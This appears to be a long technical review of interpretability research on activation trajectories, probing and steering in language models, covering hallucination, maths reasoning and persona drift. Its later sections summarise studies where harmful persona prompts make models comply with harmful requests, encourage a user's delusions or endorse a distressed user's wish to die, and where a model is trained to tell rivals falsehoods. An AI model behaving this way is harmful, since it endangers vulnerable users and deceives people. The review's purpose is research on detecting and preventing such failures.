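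*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this simpler process, in which models tend to continue in line with an answer they have already given, even when they can recognise the resulting errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

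The asymmetry between correction and corruption can also arise without an attractor. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a behaviour and breaking it are different tests. Suppose a true answer requires two components, A and B. Corrupting either one in a true run breaks the answer, but repairing only one in a false run, where both have failed, doesn't restore it. Patching one component at a time would then always corrupt the answer and never correct it, even in a network that produces only one token and has no path to get stuck on.

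In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and added up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer. In 16 to 47% of hallucinations, this total was at least 0.2 when the model started its answer, and that share was higher in larger models.

In about a fifth of these cases, the model chose a wrong first token. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, the correct answer's probability was split between "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), which left "Mos" (0.312) as the most likely token. In the other four fifths, the first token matched the correct answer and the text went wrong afterwards, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". This is further evidence that the paths don't always fork at the first token. It also weakens the claim that the model had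 the right answer available, since probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was always going to write "Levine".

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) likewise describes single tokens at which GPT-3.5 suddenly assigns high probability to one final answer. Such a token can change the outcome just by becoming part of the text.

The work closest to Akarlar's account has similar gaps. *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) defines basins by the distance of activations from a central point and follows them mainly from layer to layer. The basins depend heavily on the task. Distance separated true from false almost perfectly on one set of multi-step questions (an AUROC of 1.00 in three models) but did little better than chance on summaries in Gemma-2-2B (0.51). Those three models separated the classes best at early layers (layer 3 in two, layer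 1 in the third), so the classes may have differed in a superficial feature of the text.

Cherukuri and Varshney also moved activations from true examples towards the centre of those from false examples, and the probability of hallucination, as estimated by a classifier trained on activations, rose. But moving an activation towards the average of a class will usually raise its score for that class, whether or not the model writes anything false. They ran the edit during generation on five prompts and used the same kind of classifier to estimate the probability.

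### What the prompt predicts

Akarlar's other main result is that the activation at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, predicted each prompt's rate of false continuations. Linear probes on layer 15, each trained on 60 prompts and tested on the one left out, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates. None of 1,000 random shufflings of the rates produced a correlation this high.

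The probe seems to have learned mostly to distinguish types of prompt. Within the 22 prompts about invented things, the correlation was −0.05, and within the 14 false premises it was −0.20. It was positive only within the 14 simple facts, at 0.45, which was not statistically significant. At layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing, the overall correlation was already 0.62.

Predicting each prompt's rate without activations, from the average rate of the other prompts of its type, gives a correlation of 0.84, higher than the probe's 0.776. The activations may still be informative, but the probe's correlation is weak evidence for a hidden commitment. Akarlar accepts that the probe mainly predicts differences between types, and suggests that the prompt selects a general "regime" and that sampling decides the outcome within it.

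*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) also trains probes to estimate the probability that a model will answer a prompt incorrectly. Like Akarlar's probe, they read the prompt's activations without changing them.

### Editing the prompt's activations

The activations for a prompt are identical in its true and false runs, so they can't explain why one sample named Naypyidaw and another Yangon. They can still determine how likely each answer is, but testing this requires editing them before the model generates its first token. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes this kind of steering from steering on text that the model has already written.

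Nobody seems to have directly replicated Akarlar's patching experiment yet, but *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) made the missing edit in other models. It used 500 trivia questions and seven models, including the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where a probe on the last prompt token predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63. Adding a difference-in-means direction at that token, in one layer and at six strengths, corrected none of the wrong answers in any model.

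The result fits the earlier evidence that a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. A more basic obstacle is that one direction for "wrong answer" is the same for every question, so it can't supply the name of a particular city. Still, zero corrections is surprising, because disturbing a model usually changes a few close decisions. The pushes may have been too weak to change the answers, or so strong that they garbled them. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that edits to more layers or positions might work.

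Akarlar also tried steering before turning to patching. Adding a direction that classified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy did not reliably change the output, and removing it did not prevent hallucination. Akarlar attributes this to a curved boundary around the basin, but the results are equally consistent with the direction predicting hallucination well while having little causal effect on it.

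Editing activations at the prompt tokens works better when the target is whether the model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find one feature that is active when Gemma 2 recognises a name and another that is active when it doesn't. They steered each feature at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the instruction, and compared the effects with steering along ten random features. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the 2B model refuse almost every question, even about a well-known basketball player. Increasing the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent details about an unknown player.

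These edits changed whether the model answered, but not whether it encoded the correct answer. They were also strong, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, came closer to reducing false content. Gemma 2B-IT summarised 1,006 articles, and another model scored how far each summary departed from its source. Among the 252 worst summaries, setting ten autoencoder features of the prompt's layer-11 activations to zero lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this fall could be regression to the mean, since Suresh and colleagues chose those summaries for their high scores. The edit also replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which alone could have changed the output. Even so, this is the best evidence here that changing the prompt's activations can make an answer more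 faithful.

A patch just before the answer can also work. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) took 42 yes-or-no causal questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly. It overwrote the last prompt token's activation with one from a similar question, and more than half of the answers became correct. The questions don't test hallucination, and the patch was at the last of 28 layers, where an activation nearly determines the next token. But the model had not yet written a wrong answer, which may be why this patch succeeded more often than Akarlar's.

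Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and admitting ignorance in ten models. They measured it before the first token:

Δ = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an admission of ignorance)

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, and Δ was positive or zero for 27% of the questions that had no answer.

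Nguyen and colleagues then scaled the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward layers that contribute to Δ. Multiplying the outputs that favour answering by 10 nearly eliminated unnecessary admissions of ignorance. Multiplying those that favour admitting ignorance, even by 1,000, left unsupported answers largely unchanged. So pushing a model towards an unsupported answer can be much easier than pushing it away from one, even before it has generated any tokens that could trap it.

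## Mathematical reasoning: where steering by the trajectory does help

The best evidence that a trajectory can guide an edit comes from step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In two experiments, researchers compared a model's activations with those from successful solutions and pushed the model's activations back towards them when the difference grew too large. Accuracy rose in both experiments, but neither tested adding a constant vector of the same size, so the gains could come from adding a useful direction rather than from following the trajectory.

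### Where right and wrong solutions separate

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and one trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They prompted each model to begin its steps with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and recorded the activation at the token just before each marker and just before the final answer. A five-step solution becomes a path of six points.

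Much of this path reflects how far the solution has progressed. A probe distinguished the point before Step 1 from all other points with over 99% accuracy, and probes trained on one version of the model mostly worked on the other two.

To compare right and wrong solutions, Sun and colleagues measured the distance between successive points at the last layer of the instruction-tuned model, using GSM8K:

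| Movement | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to final answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Activations during wrong solutions start out like those during right ones, then move less near the end. A classifier that used late points predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC up to 0.87, while predictions from early movement had an average AUROC of 0.63.

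The paper's results give little support to its conclusion that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself. The late features, which combine the final activation with the movement over the last step, had a best AUROC of 0.853 averaged over three random seeds, compared with 0.859 for the final activation alone. The classifier's performance also depended on the task and format. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, and to 0.60 on GSM8K solutions written without the required format.

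### Steering back towards an average path

For the steering experiment, Sun and colleagues compressed each activation to 128 dimensions by principal component analysis. Let z_j be the compressed activation at step j, and μ_j its average over correct training solutions. The sequence of averages is the "ideal" path. As the model writes, the program computes

δ_j = ‖z_j − μ_j‖

D_j = the sum of the deviations δ so far

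Each step has a limit for δ_j and another for D_j, which together form the tolerance band. If either value exceeds its limit, the program edits the activation:

h_j ← h_j + α·Δz_j·U

Δz_j is the gap μ_j − z_j in the first 32 dimensions, U converts it back to a full activation, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, a gap of 4 shrinks to 2. Suppose the limits are 3 for a single deviation and 5 for the total. A solution that deviates by 2 at every step stays within the first limit, but its total reaches 6 after three steps and triggers an edit. Only this cumulative trigger uses the history of the path, and Sun and colleagues do not report a test without it.

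Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems that the model originally answered in six steps, and from 67.69% to 75.38% on seven-step problems. At least 97% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer.

These percentages are consistent with 171 six-step and 65 seven-step questions, for net gains of 13 and 5 correct answers. The six-step gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004 even if the edit made three correct answers wrong), but the seven-step gain could be. If accuracy did not change on the other questions, the 18 extra correct answers would add 1.4 percentage points on the full test of 1,319 questions.

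The nearest comparison with a fixed vector is another experiment in the same paper. Sun and colleagues computed a direction away from the model's activations when it is about to answer, and added it just before the answer. Applied to every solution, it raised accuracy by 0.38 or 0.45 points, depending on the layers. Applied only to the 12% of solutions that the classifier flagged as likely failures, it raised accuracy by 0.76 points, or about 10 questions. So a well-timed fixed vector achieved roughly half the apparent gain of the path-following method. This isn't a proper control, because the two methods also differ in direction, layers and number of edits.

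The classifier was more valuable for limiting the damage from harmful interventions. Inserting "Wait, let me double check." before every final answer cut accuracy by 30.5 points, compared with 0.7 points when it was inserted only in solutions the classifier flagged.

Steering towards μ_j has no obvious way to correct a calculation, since an average can't supply the numbers a particular solution needs. Sun and colleagues also fitted the ideal path at the last layer, where later tokens can't attend to an edit. If they applied the edit there too, it could work only by changing the next token. The next token at that position is normally "Step", and the model always wrote its top-scoring token, so an edit that left "Step" on top would have changed nothing. The useful edits may therefore have made the model extend its current step or put off its answer. The edited solutions would settle this, but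 the published results don't include them.

### Steering by phase

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, object to comparing solutions by step number, because the second step may be preparation in one solution and the main calculation in another. They also suspect that many correctness probes mainly detect hard questions. On GSM8K, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations 15% of the way through a solution predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.72 across questions, but only 0.56 when comparing right and wrong solutions to the same question.

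Their method, PAIR, therefore compares solutions to the same question at the same relative position. They sampled 32 solutions to each question and divided each into K phases. Step j of an L-step solution belongs to phase

b = 1 + round[(j − 1)(K − 1)/(L − 1)]

With K = 5, the steps of a three-step solution fall into phases 1, 3 and 5. For each phase, He and colleagues trained a linear score s_b that ranks activations from successful solutions above those from failed ones, and took its direction w_b for steering:

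h_t ← h_t + λ_t·w_b

λ_t = min(λ_max, α·max(τ_b − s_b(h_t), 0))

Three quarters of successful activations score above the reference τ_b, and the edit changes only activations that score below it. On GSM8K, α and λ_max were both 5, so a shortfall of 0.4 produces a push of 2, and any shortfall of 1 or more produces the maximum push of 5.

He and colleagues tested steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either in one phase or in all of them:

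| Accuracy, % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.3 | 42.0 | 74.6 |
| Phase 1 only | 83.3 | 47.3 | 76.0 |
| Phase 2 only | 82.6 | 44.7 | 70.6 |
| Phase 3 only | 80.0 | 42.0 | 69.3 |
| Phase 4 only | 79.3 | 42.7 | 76.0 |
| Phase 5 only | 79.3 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| All phases | 84.6 | 47.3 | 76.0 |

On GSM8K, steering in all phases corrected 38.7% of the wrong solutions and spoiled 3.3% of the correct ones. These percentages exaggerate the benefit because far more solutions were correct to begin with. The paper lists 500 test questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 500 rounds to the baseline accuracy of 79.3%. The figures fit 150 questions, with 12 of 31 wrong answers corrected and 4 of 119 correct answers spoiled. With those counts, correcting eight answers and spoiling eight would give rates of 26% and 7% without improving accuracy.

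A split of 12 to 4 could still be chance (p = 0.08). MATH-500 shows a similar split of about 11 to 3, and the two together are much stronger evidence of a real effect (p = 0.005). On the logic puzzles, the edit corrected about 11 answers and spoiled about 10, so it changed which answers were correct with almost no net gain.

Steering often worked best in early phases, although late phases were easier to read. The last phase separated successful from failed solutions best, with an AUROC of 0.76 on GSM8K, but steering there didn't change whether any GSM8K answer was correct. The mismatch between reading and steering therefore occurs across time as well as across layers. He and colleagues explain that late activations are closer to the outcome, while early edits can affect more of the remaining solution. Their choice of layer probably strengthens this effect, because they too edited the last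 layer, where edits can affect later tokens only through the words the model writes. Changing the wording early can lead to a different solution, as it did when Xie added one word to a prompt, but a change near the end can affect only the little that remains of the solution.

### Following the path or adding a useful direction

In PAIR, steering in phase 1 alone gave exactly the same accuracy as steering in all phases on MATH-500 and the logic puzzles, and fell only two questions short on GSM8K. Switching directions as the solution advanced therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. The phase 1 steering still depended on the activation's current score, but not on how the activation had been changing.

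Neither Sun and colleagues nor He and colleagues ran a constant-vector control of equal size or tested random directions. For Sun and colleagues' method, a good control would intervene at the same steps and with the same magnitude, but replace each correction with the average correction for failing solutions. If accuracy rose as much, a useful direction would be enough to explain the gain. Making the same number of edits at random steps would test whether the tolerance band selects the right steps.

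Random directions would measure the effect of disturbance alone. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes such a control for steering between styles of reasoning. It compares the chosen direction with N random ones, of which k do at least as well, and computes

p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

With 20 random directions, the chosen one has to beat them all to reach p = 0.048.

A useful constant direction may not exist for every task. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle where the goal is to combine some of six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including the moves it takes back, and a program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable. For example, given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the move 10 × 50 = 500 keeps the target reachable,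 since 500 − 75 = 425.

By the end of the search, probes predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered along probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. In the best cases, steering attention heads corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. Steering before every move changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Steering the looped models in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* was similarly unhelpful, although the effects lasted about 32 tokens.

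These failures make the gains on maths problems more interesting, because they show that adding a direction that predicts correctness is clearly not enough in general. But the failures don't show that following a path would have worked better. Nobody has tried a tolerance band on the number puzzle, where we could easily check whether each edit makes the target reachable again.

### Using the path to decide when to think

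A trajectory can also guide control without anyone editing it. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded one activation per turn in long conversations and measured how sharply the path bent:

κ_t = cosine of the angle between h_t − h_{t−1} and h_{t−1} − h_{t−2}

A κ of 1 means the path continues in the same direction, and −1 means it reverses. On maths, coding and customer-service tasks, failed conversations had averages 0.03 to 0.15 lower than successful ones. Most averages were negative, but κ would average about −0.5 even if each turn's activation were an independent draw around a fixed centre, so a negative average needn't mean that the activations were going back along their earlier path.

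Liang and colleagues used κ to decide when Qwen3 models should write out their reasoning before acting. On τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, average success rose from 24.1% with no written reasoning to 39.4% with this method. The method also had the models write out their reasoning on the first two turns of every conversation. Doing only that gave about 34.9%, so using κ added about 4.5 points. Reasoning on every turn gave 35.3%, so more reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain.

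A second trigger switched reasoning on when the spread of the path was growing quickly, which was more typical of successful conversations in the data. It still averaged 38.1%, close to the κ trigger's 39.4%. Detecting imminent failure may therefore matter less than reasoning on some of the later turns. Liang and colleagues did not test reasoning on randomly chosen turns.

### Reasoning without words

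COCONUT, a method for training models to reason without writing, lets a layer's activations shape its later ones without going through the text. The model feeds its last-layer activation back in as the next input, which *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes as

h_t = F(prompt, e_1, …, e_t)

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here F is the network, e_t is an input that replaces a word, and g either leaves the activation unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of these "latent thoughts", the model writes its answer. Since each thought feeds directly into the next, the trajectory should matter more in this model than in an ordinary one.

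Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, in this way on GSM8K. It used six latent thoughts per problem. They compared the paths behind correct and incorrect answers:

| Statistic | Definition | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Typical distance from the path's centre | 19.81 | 19.39 |
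| Curvature | Sum of the turning angles | 9.32 | 9.38 |
| Smoothness | Average cosine between successive thoughts | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Straightness | Net distance divided by distance travelled | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Only the spread differed significantly (p = 0.023), and a difference of that size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55.

A classifier trained on the thoughts themselves initially looked better. It identified 76% of correct paths and 73% of incorrect ones. But when Wang and colleagues used it to choose among 32 paths for the same question, accuracy rose only from 31.1% to 31.4%. One possible explanation, based on the distinction He and colleagues draw, is that the classifier detects which questions are hard but not which path is good.

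The thoughts can still matter when their shapes are similar. When Wang and colleagues replaced the thoughts entirely with noise, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in five attempts fell from 39.2% to 12.6%. But *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping latent thoughts between questions on a multiple-choice exam had almost no effect. Accuracy in a COCONUT version of Llama 3 8B went from 60.9% to 61.0%, whereas swapping written reasoning cut accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

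The model may have been able to answer many exam questions without intermediate reasoning. Swapped thoughts also resemble the model's usual inputs, while pure noise doesn't, so some of the damage from noise could come from its being unfamiliar to the model. Swapping thoughts on maths problems would separate these explanations. Neither experiment changed the shape of a path while preserving its content.

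### Copying one reasoning state

A single activation from written reasoning can sometimes be enough to produce a correct solution. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two models solve GSM8K problems step by step, then answer the same problems with only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% with reasoning and 8.7% without. They copied the activation of one reasoning token into the last prompt token of the direct-answer run, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

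At least one such patch led Llama to the right answer on 99.5% of the questions, including nearly all those its step-by-step reasoning had got wrong. But a question counted as a success if any patch worked, and a 100-token solution allows at least 1,600 combinations of token and layer. Single patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time on average, compared with 22.0% for those from the last quarter.

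The content of the activation mattered. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked. However, the patches may have helped more by making the model reason than by giving it a solution. The patched model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out its working despite the instruction, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer.

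When the model had room to write, patching at the best single relative position and layer in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered up to 80% of the questions. No location in the later quarters recovered more than 24%. Most of the calculation comes after the first quarter, so an early patch probably starts a new solution rather than delivering a finished one. The patch would then work through the path that follows it, much as the subtraction worked through the ramp in the second toy model.

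An experimenter could test whether the patch carries anything specific to the problem by copying an activation from the same point in the reasoning for a different problem. If the model then solved its own problem as often as with the original patch, the patch would be switching on step-by-step reasoning. If it succeeded less often, or began to solve the other problem, the activation would be carrying part of a particular solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues report only the random-vector control, which can't distinguish these cases.

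## Conversations in which the meaning of a direction changes

Projections onto a direction can be compared across a text only if the direction means the same thing throughout. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. For some questions, the direction they had fitted ranked false answers above true ones after a few turns. In the best-known work on drift, Lu and colleagues interpret movement along a fixed direction as the model leaving its usual character, and they limit that movement to prevent harm.

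### Factuality directions that reverse

Lampinen and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of them with "yes" as the true answer. They gave each question to Gemma 3 27B twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. A logistic regression then learned to separate factual replies from non-factual ones. If φ is its score before conversion to a probability, the margin is the sum over all questions of

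φ(question, factual reply) − φ(question, non-factual reply)

A negative margin means that the non-factual replies score higher.

Lampinen and colleagues fitted their first direction on questions with no earlier conversation. It failed an easy test, with the margin turning negative when the prompt announced that it was opposite day and gave two examples of reversed answers. The direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually also the true one. They therefore added opposite-day questions, still labelled by the real facts, to the training data and used the resulting direction from then on.

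They replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the replies. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points they tested generic questions, mostly basic science, and questions relevant to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but turned negative for relevant ones in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

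| Accuracy, % | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

The results for generic questions are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the regression performed best on such questions, including after these conversations. But the difference between generic and relevant questions appeared at every layer where they could reliably decode factuality.

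The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. The 12-billion-parameter version showed a smaller reversal, and the 4-billion version barely changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. The scripted argument is good evidence for this, since a lasting change of belief wouldn't reverse with every message.

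### A reversal without a change of belief

Suppose the activation at the reply has two dimensions. The first averages 1 for a true reply and −1 for a false one. The second averages 1 if the reply suits the role the model is playing and −1 if it doesn't. Their noise is independent, with variance 4 in the first dimension and 3 in the second.

The model first plays an honest assistant, so true replies average (1, 1) and false ones average (−1, −1). The Fisher discriminant is (2/4, 2/3), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to unit length. Later the model plays a mystic, and true replies about chakras no longer suit the role, so they now average (1, −1) and false ones average (−1, 1).

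| Average projection onto (0.6, 0.8) | True reply | False reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.4 | −1.4 | 2.8 |
| Later, general science | 1.4 | −1.4 | 2.8 |
| Later, chakras | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The projection has reversed for chakras, but the dimension that represents truth hasn't changed. The direction mixed truth with suitability from the beginning, because the regression couldn't separate the two using the original questions.

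Refitting on only the later chakras questions gives (0.6, −0.8). This direction separates true from false as well as the first direction originally did, but the cosine between the two directions is −0.28. Fitting on the early and late chakras questions together gives (1, 0), along which true and false differ by 2 at both points.

Adding opposite-day questions makes the fit mixed in this way, but it may not separate everything that matters. The model gives false answers on opposite day as part of an open game, whereas it presents them in earnest in the chakras conversation. A direction for "true according to the speaker" could therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakras conversation.

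*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the same ambiguity with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer always match. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, a truth probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe fitted on both had an AUROC of 1.000, so the activations still contained the truth. However, the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may only have detected a copy of it.

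Role-play alone doesn't always move a truth direction this far. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. Prompts and worked examples made the model speak in character but had little effect on its truth representations. Even after fine-tuning on answers in character, false claims from the figure's era moved by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", the fine-tuned model defended these claims in 14% of cases.

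These results each indicate that a model can assert something for a role without treating it as true, but they make the size of Gemma's reversal harder to explain. The longer conversation, the different model or the choice of probe could account for it. Challenging Gemma in this way after the chakras conversation would help show how easily its new answers could be changed.

### The same edit at different points

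In the main experiments, the reply was already in the text when Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activation, so they couldn't test whether the direction influenced the reply. For steering, they fitted another direction at the token before the reply to predict whether the true answer was "yes".

Adding this direction with no earlier conversation pushed Gemma towards "Yes". The same edit pushed Gemma towards "No" on questions about chakras after the chakras conversation, but still towards "Yes" on questions about consciousness after the consciousness conversation. A constant edit can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect later in a conversation.

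The reversal could mean that the direction encodes something different after the chakras conversation. It could also mean that later layers use the same information differently. Suppose

log odds of "Yes" = r·x

where x encodes whether the true answer is "yes", and r is 1 for a role that follows the facts and −1 for one that contradicts them. Adding 2 to x raises the log odds by 2 in the first role and lowers them by 2 in the second, although x means the same thing in both. Gemma's accuracy of 0% on chakras, where half the true answers were "yes" and half "no", is what r = −1 would produce.

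Refitting the direction after the conversation could help separate these explanations. If the new direction pointed the opposite way, the encoding would have changed. If it matched the old one, the change would more likely be in how later layers use it. Lampinen and colleagues warn that their steering experiment doesn't test the factuality directions from their main results, because it edits a different token.

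### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues started from 275 roles, such as "consultant", "bard" and "ghost". They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role from each of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Another model selected the responses that were fully in character. Averaging their activations gave a vector for each role, and the axis is

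v = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

The direction along which the role vectors varied most was similar to the contrast between assistant and character, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. That contrast is therefore a large part of how roles differ, and not just a result of the subtraction.

Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved the model away from the assistant end of this axis, while technical questions and well-defined tasks kept it there. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which lowered the projection. After enough ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the assistant range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. This fits the earlier finding that the projection's level depends mostly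 on the latest message.

To see what behaviour follows, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining the roles with ten harmless questions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model complied more often when the opening turn was further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27% of the variance. The role itself also mattered, as "demon" led to more harmful responses than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

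Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping to limit this movement. Their floor has the same form as the cap described earlier, with min in place of max:

h ← h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections across their role-play and default responses. They applied the floor at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

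Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona and then ask a harmful question. Without capping or steering, the models gave harmful responses 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The reduction may be slightly overstated, because they also used these results to choose the layers and threshold.

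The evidence for longer conversations comes from a few case studies in which the same user messages were replayed with the floor in place. In one, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the floor it recognised the crisis. In another, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about conscious AI, but with the floor it responded more cautiously. The changes are striking, but these case studies don't give a rate of harm across many drifting conversations.

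### Arresting the drift or holding the level

The formula for the floor uses only the current projection, not its slope or earlier values. If the projections over five turns would have been 3, 2, 1, −1 and −3, a floor at 0 changes them to 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, assuming the altered text has no effect on later projections. The early decline remains, and the curve flattens only when it reaches the floor.

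In the 1,100 persona prompts, the persona was in place before the model wrote anything, so there was no gradual drift to stop. The reduction of nearly 60% therefore shows that maintaining a minimum level can be enough. In the case studies, the floor both stopped the decline and kept the level up, so we can't tell which mattered. Capping also changed the model's earlier replies, so its last reply followed a different text.

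The floor, set at the 25th percentile, was close to the default assistant's average projection. If the assistant's projections are roughly symmetric around that average, the floor raises about half of them even in ordinary conversations. Capping then acts partly as a constant shift, as it did with low thresholds in the coding experiment. Constant steering towards the assistant also reduced harmful responses to persona prompts, but the main capping results compare the floor only with no intervention.

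Three edits to the same drifting conversation could separate drift from level:

| Edit | If the level matters | If the drift matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the projection flat at a low level | Harmful | Safe |
| Raise the whole curve so that it falls as usual but ends in the safe range | Safe | Harmful |
| Apply the floor only to the last reply | Safe | Harmful |

The first two should use the same text so that the model's earlier replies don't differ as well. The third also leaves those replies unchanged, so if it failed, either the drift or the earlier replies could be responsible.

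"Arresting" may be the wrong description, because a layer's activations affect its own later activations only through the text. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed single layers of Llama-3.1-8B towards a persona and found that the push had almost entirely disappeared by the next step. The push should disappear even without a restoring force, although they describe the model as restoring its earlier state.

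Capping movement along the Assistant Axis doesn't always change behaviour. In *Social Priors* (2026), four adapted versions of a model had all moved away from the base model along this axis, the antisocial version furthest. Capping left the behaviour studied, "own-world endorsement", at 0.9999 when the prompts concerned perception and 0.9691 when they concerned action. These scores could have fallen a long way if movement along the axis had been the cause. The shift was between models rather than over the turns of a conversation, but the result shows that a clear shift along the axis can accompany a behaviour without sustaining it.

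### Checking a drift curve

Refitting the direction in each context shows whether the original one still applies. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) refitted the Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate fits in English had a cosine of 0.969. Two Swahili fits had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so sampling noise explains little of the Swahili result.

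In all 30 other languages, the model's average default state was below the floor calibrated on English. If a user switched from English to Swahili, the model's projection onto the English axis could therefore fall even though nobody had asked it to play a character. Yoo and colleagues also found that steering against a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than steering against the English one, so the difference in direction had only a small effect on behaviour in this test.

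Even ordinary background text can change a direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the difference between activations for true and false statements in four models, with and without a passage of context. The two differences never pointed in exactly the same direction, and the angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model knew. Those passages were also longer (82 words on average, against 51), so contradiction may not fully explain the larger angle.

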